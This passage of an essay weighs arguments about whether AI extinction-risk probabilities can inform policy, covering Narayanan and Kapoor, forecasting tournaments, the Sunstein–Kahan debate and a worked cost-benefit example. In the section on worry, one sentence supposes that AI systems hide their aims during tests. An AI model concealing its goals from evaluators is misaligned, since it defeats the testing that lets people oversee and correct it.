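Both arguments assume that somebody can say roughly how likely an AI catastrophe is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think governments should not rely on such forecasts, though they don't object to them as research or to companies using them.

One way to justify a probability is to count similar past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. People have tried to estimate AI risk by comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can learn nothing from these comparisons about whether people will build superhuman AI or lose control of it.

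Another way to estimate a probability is to use a well-tested theory. Scientists have never recorded an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often a huge one should occur. There is no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

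Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions, which she might offer as a reason to trust her, can't show whether she overestimates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of getting the better score under a standard scoring rule.

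The number is so large because the two forecasters face different events and because the 1% minimum affects only one event in a hundred. A test of only rare events would be much quicker. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose actual chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, whereas if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5% (0.99^300). Researchers could therefore identify people who grossly overestimate rare events. It would be harder to show that someone who is good at forecasting rare bank failures and earthquakes can also judge the danger from AI.

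Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons why the estimates may be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and among those who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Both reasons are plausible. They also point out that under a standard scoring rule, a forecaster who is unsure which of several figures is right does best to report their mean, although the median may be closer to what she believes. If she considers 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally likely, the median is 1% and the mean is 3.7%. But the mean is the correct figure for calculating expected harm, so reporting it doesn't inflate the estimate.

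Their last argument is that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Even a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills billions would seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, so a government that acted on that figure would have to explain where it came from to everyone who lost out as a result.

Forecasters have replied to some of these objections. Philip Tetlock, who helped organise the tournament, argues that events often look more unusual than they are. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but many had withdrawn from international agreements or changed currency under pressure. Researchers have also found a way to score forecasts that nobody can check for decades, by rewarding people for predicting one another's answers. In tests on real questions,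 such as the effects of COVID-19 policies, this worked as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept those results but think the method would fail for AI, because when there is little evidence to study, the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to start from the last tournament's published median.

Perhaps the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor came from a reader of their essay, who argued that the uncertainty applies to their position too. They claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about the odds of an AI catastrophe and has no more data behind it than the forecasts they criticise. They place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, but this is a view about government and doesn't make their own judgement more reliable.

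Another reader asked what the forecasts assume people will do. If astronomers were certain that we would deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. A government therefore needs to know how high the risk would be without its policy. That risk is very hard to define for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so that they can sell them.

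### Worry without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor say the tournament's figures reflect how much different groups "fret about AI" more than anything else. If they are right, there may be no sound probability to compare worry with. An expert's worry might then match her estimate only because the estimate expresses that worry, and the match would not be evidence about the danger.

People can worry more or less reasonably without estimating a probability. Agar and Vilaça call new evidence about the threat an intrinsic cause of a change in worry, and anything else that changes worry an extrinsic cause. A discovery that AI systems hide their aims during tests is a reason to worry more, and a reliable method for exposing those aims would be a reason to worry less. Someone who refuses to give any probability can still respond to both. A new *Terminator* film is an extrinsic cause and shouldn't change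 how much she worries, though Agar and Vilaça allow that a film could do good if it raised worry that had been too low.

This standard applies only to changes in worry. Two people could both adjust their worry in the right direction after every new piece of evidence, even if one was terrified throughout and the other barely interested. We couldn't use the standard to judge which of them started with the right amount of worry.

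### Errors or value judgements

Davies and Roy-Stang treat it as a bias when people judge the same harm differently depending on what caused it. Some scholars think people are often right to do this, because two disasters that kill the same number of people can differ in who chose the risk and who profited from it.

The disagreement became a public exchange in the Harvard Law Review in 2006. Sunstein had argued that people's fears often rest on errors such as probability neglect, and that expert agencies should use cost-benefit analysis to keep those errors out of policy. But he also counts fear itself as a harm, so he favours reducing even unjustified fear when the benefits exceed the costs.

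In *Fear of Democracy*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues objected that many of these supposed errors express people's views about how to live and how to run a society. An agency that corrects them may be overruling citizens' values while claiming only to correct factual mistakes. The philosopher Sabine Roeser similarly argues that emotions such as fear, indignation and sympathy can help people notice morally important features of a risk, such as whether people consented to it, whether those in danger share the benefits and whether anyone can control it. On this view, dread of nuclear power, and perhaps of AI, can express a reasonable objection to the kind of risk involved.

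Sunstein's best reply is that people apply their values to what they believe about the world, and those beliefs can be wrong. If a man wants to ban a technology because he thinks it is a thousand times more dangerous than it is, a government that corrects him hasn't overruled his values. A government that spends money on reducing a dreaded risk also has less to spend on risks that people fear less, and the people who die from those didn't consent to them either.

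Sunstein could also point to the polls in which liberals became more concerned about extinction and conservatives didn't. If concern were mainly a perception of unfairness or lack of consent, it should have risen in both groups, because AI companies didn't ask conservatives for permission any more than they asked liberals. Kahan would probably answer that people with different ideas of a good society notice different wrongs. That may be true, but then their feelings are a less useful guide to whether a wrong has occurred.

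The best reply to Sunstein is that counting expected deaths also involves a value judgement. An agency that counts a death from rock climbing the same as a death from a neighbour's chemical plant has decided that consent doesn't matter, and no experiment could show that decision is right. Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead people. She proposes checking them against the facts and against other emotions, such as sympathy for patients waiting for a treatment that AI might discover.

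These replies are largely compatible. Lack of consent is a reason to object to a risk, but it doesn't make the risk more likely. Appealing to values can therefore justify a person's anger at AI companies better than it can justify fear that keeps her awake because she expects to die.

### Ruth at 2%

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone this century, and she strongly favours a law to slow AI development. Her opinion might look like probability neglect because she thinks this outcome is unlikely.

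A simple cost-benefit analysis of the kind Sunstein recommends doesn't show that it is. A 2% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 160 million lives, which is more than enough to justify government action. Whether this particular law is justified depends on its effects. It would save 40 million lives in expectation if it reduced the chance from 2% to 1.5%, but only 8 million if it reduced the chance to 1.9%. If it also delayed by five years new medicines that would have saved 2 million people a year, the delay would lead to 10 million deaths, more than the smaller reduction would prevent. Ruth can't tell from her 2% estimate which of these effects is closer to the truth.

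To test for probability neglect, we could ask her how strongly she would want the law if the chance of extinction were 0.0002%, or if the law barely reduced that chance. If she wanted it just as strongly in both cases, Sunstein would have good reason to think she was reacting to the idea of extinction and ignoring its probability.

But Ruth might explain that nobody asked her permission to take this risk, and that a few people will become extremely rich if AI goes well, while everyone will die if it goes badly. A surgeon who operates on a patient without permission wrongs him even if the operation had a 98% chance of success. Roeser could say that Ruth is indignant about something real that the calculation leaves out.

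Even an objection based on consent depends partly on probability. Drivers expose pedestrians to a small risk without asking them, yet hardly anyone wants to ban driving. If Ruth accepts that, she must think some risks are small enough to impose on people, so her view of the law should depend at least a little on the odds. Her reason also supports policies other than a slowdown. If the country chose in a fair vote to go ahead, her objection would lose much of its force, at least with respect to the country's own citizens. If she remained just as opposed, consent was probably not her main reason.

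Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 2% itself, because a government that slowed AI on the basis that many people shared Ruth's guess couldn't justify the figure to the companies and users who lost out from the slowdown. Ruth could answer that the companies can't justify a lower figure to her. Who has to justify their figure depends on whether the state needs a good reason to restrict companies' freedom to build powerful AI, or companies need a good reason to expose people to its dangers.

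Her worry should be judged separately from her support for the law. She could think the matter through in an afternoon, write to her representative and rarely feel anxious about it again. If she instead lies awake every night with nothing more she can usefully do, her worry is harming her without making anyone safer, even if she is right about the law.
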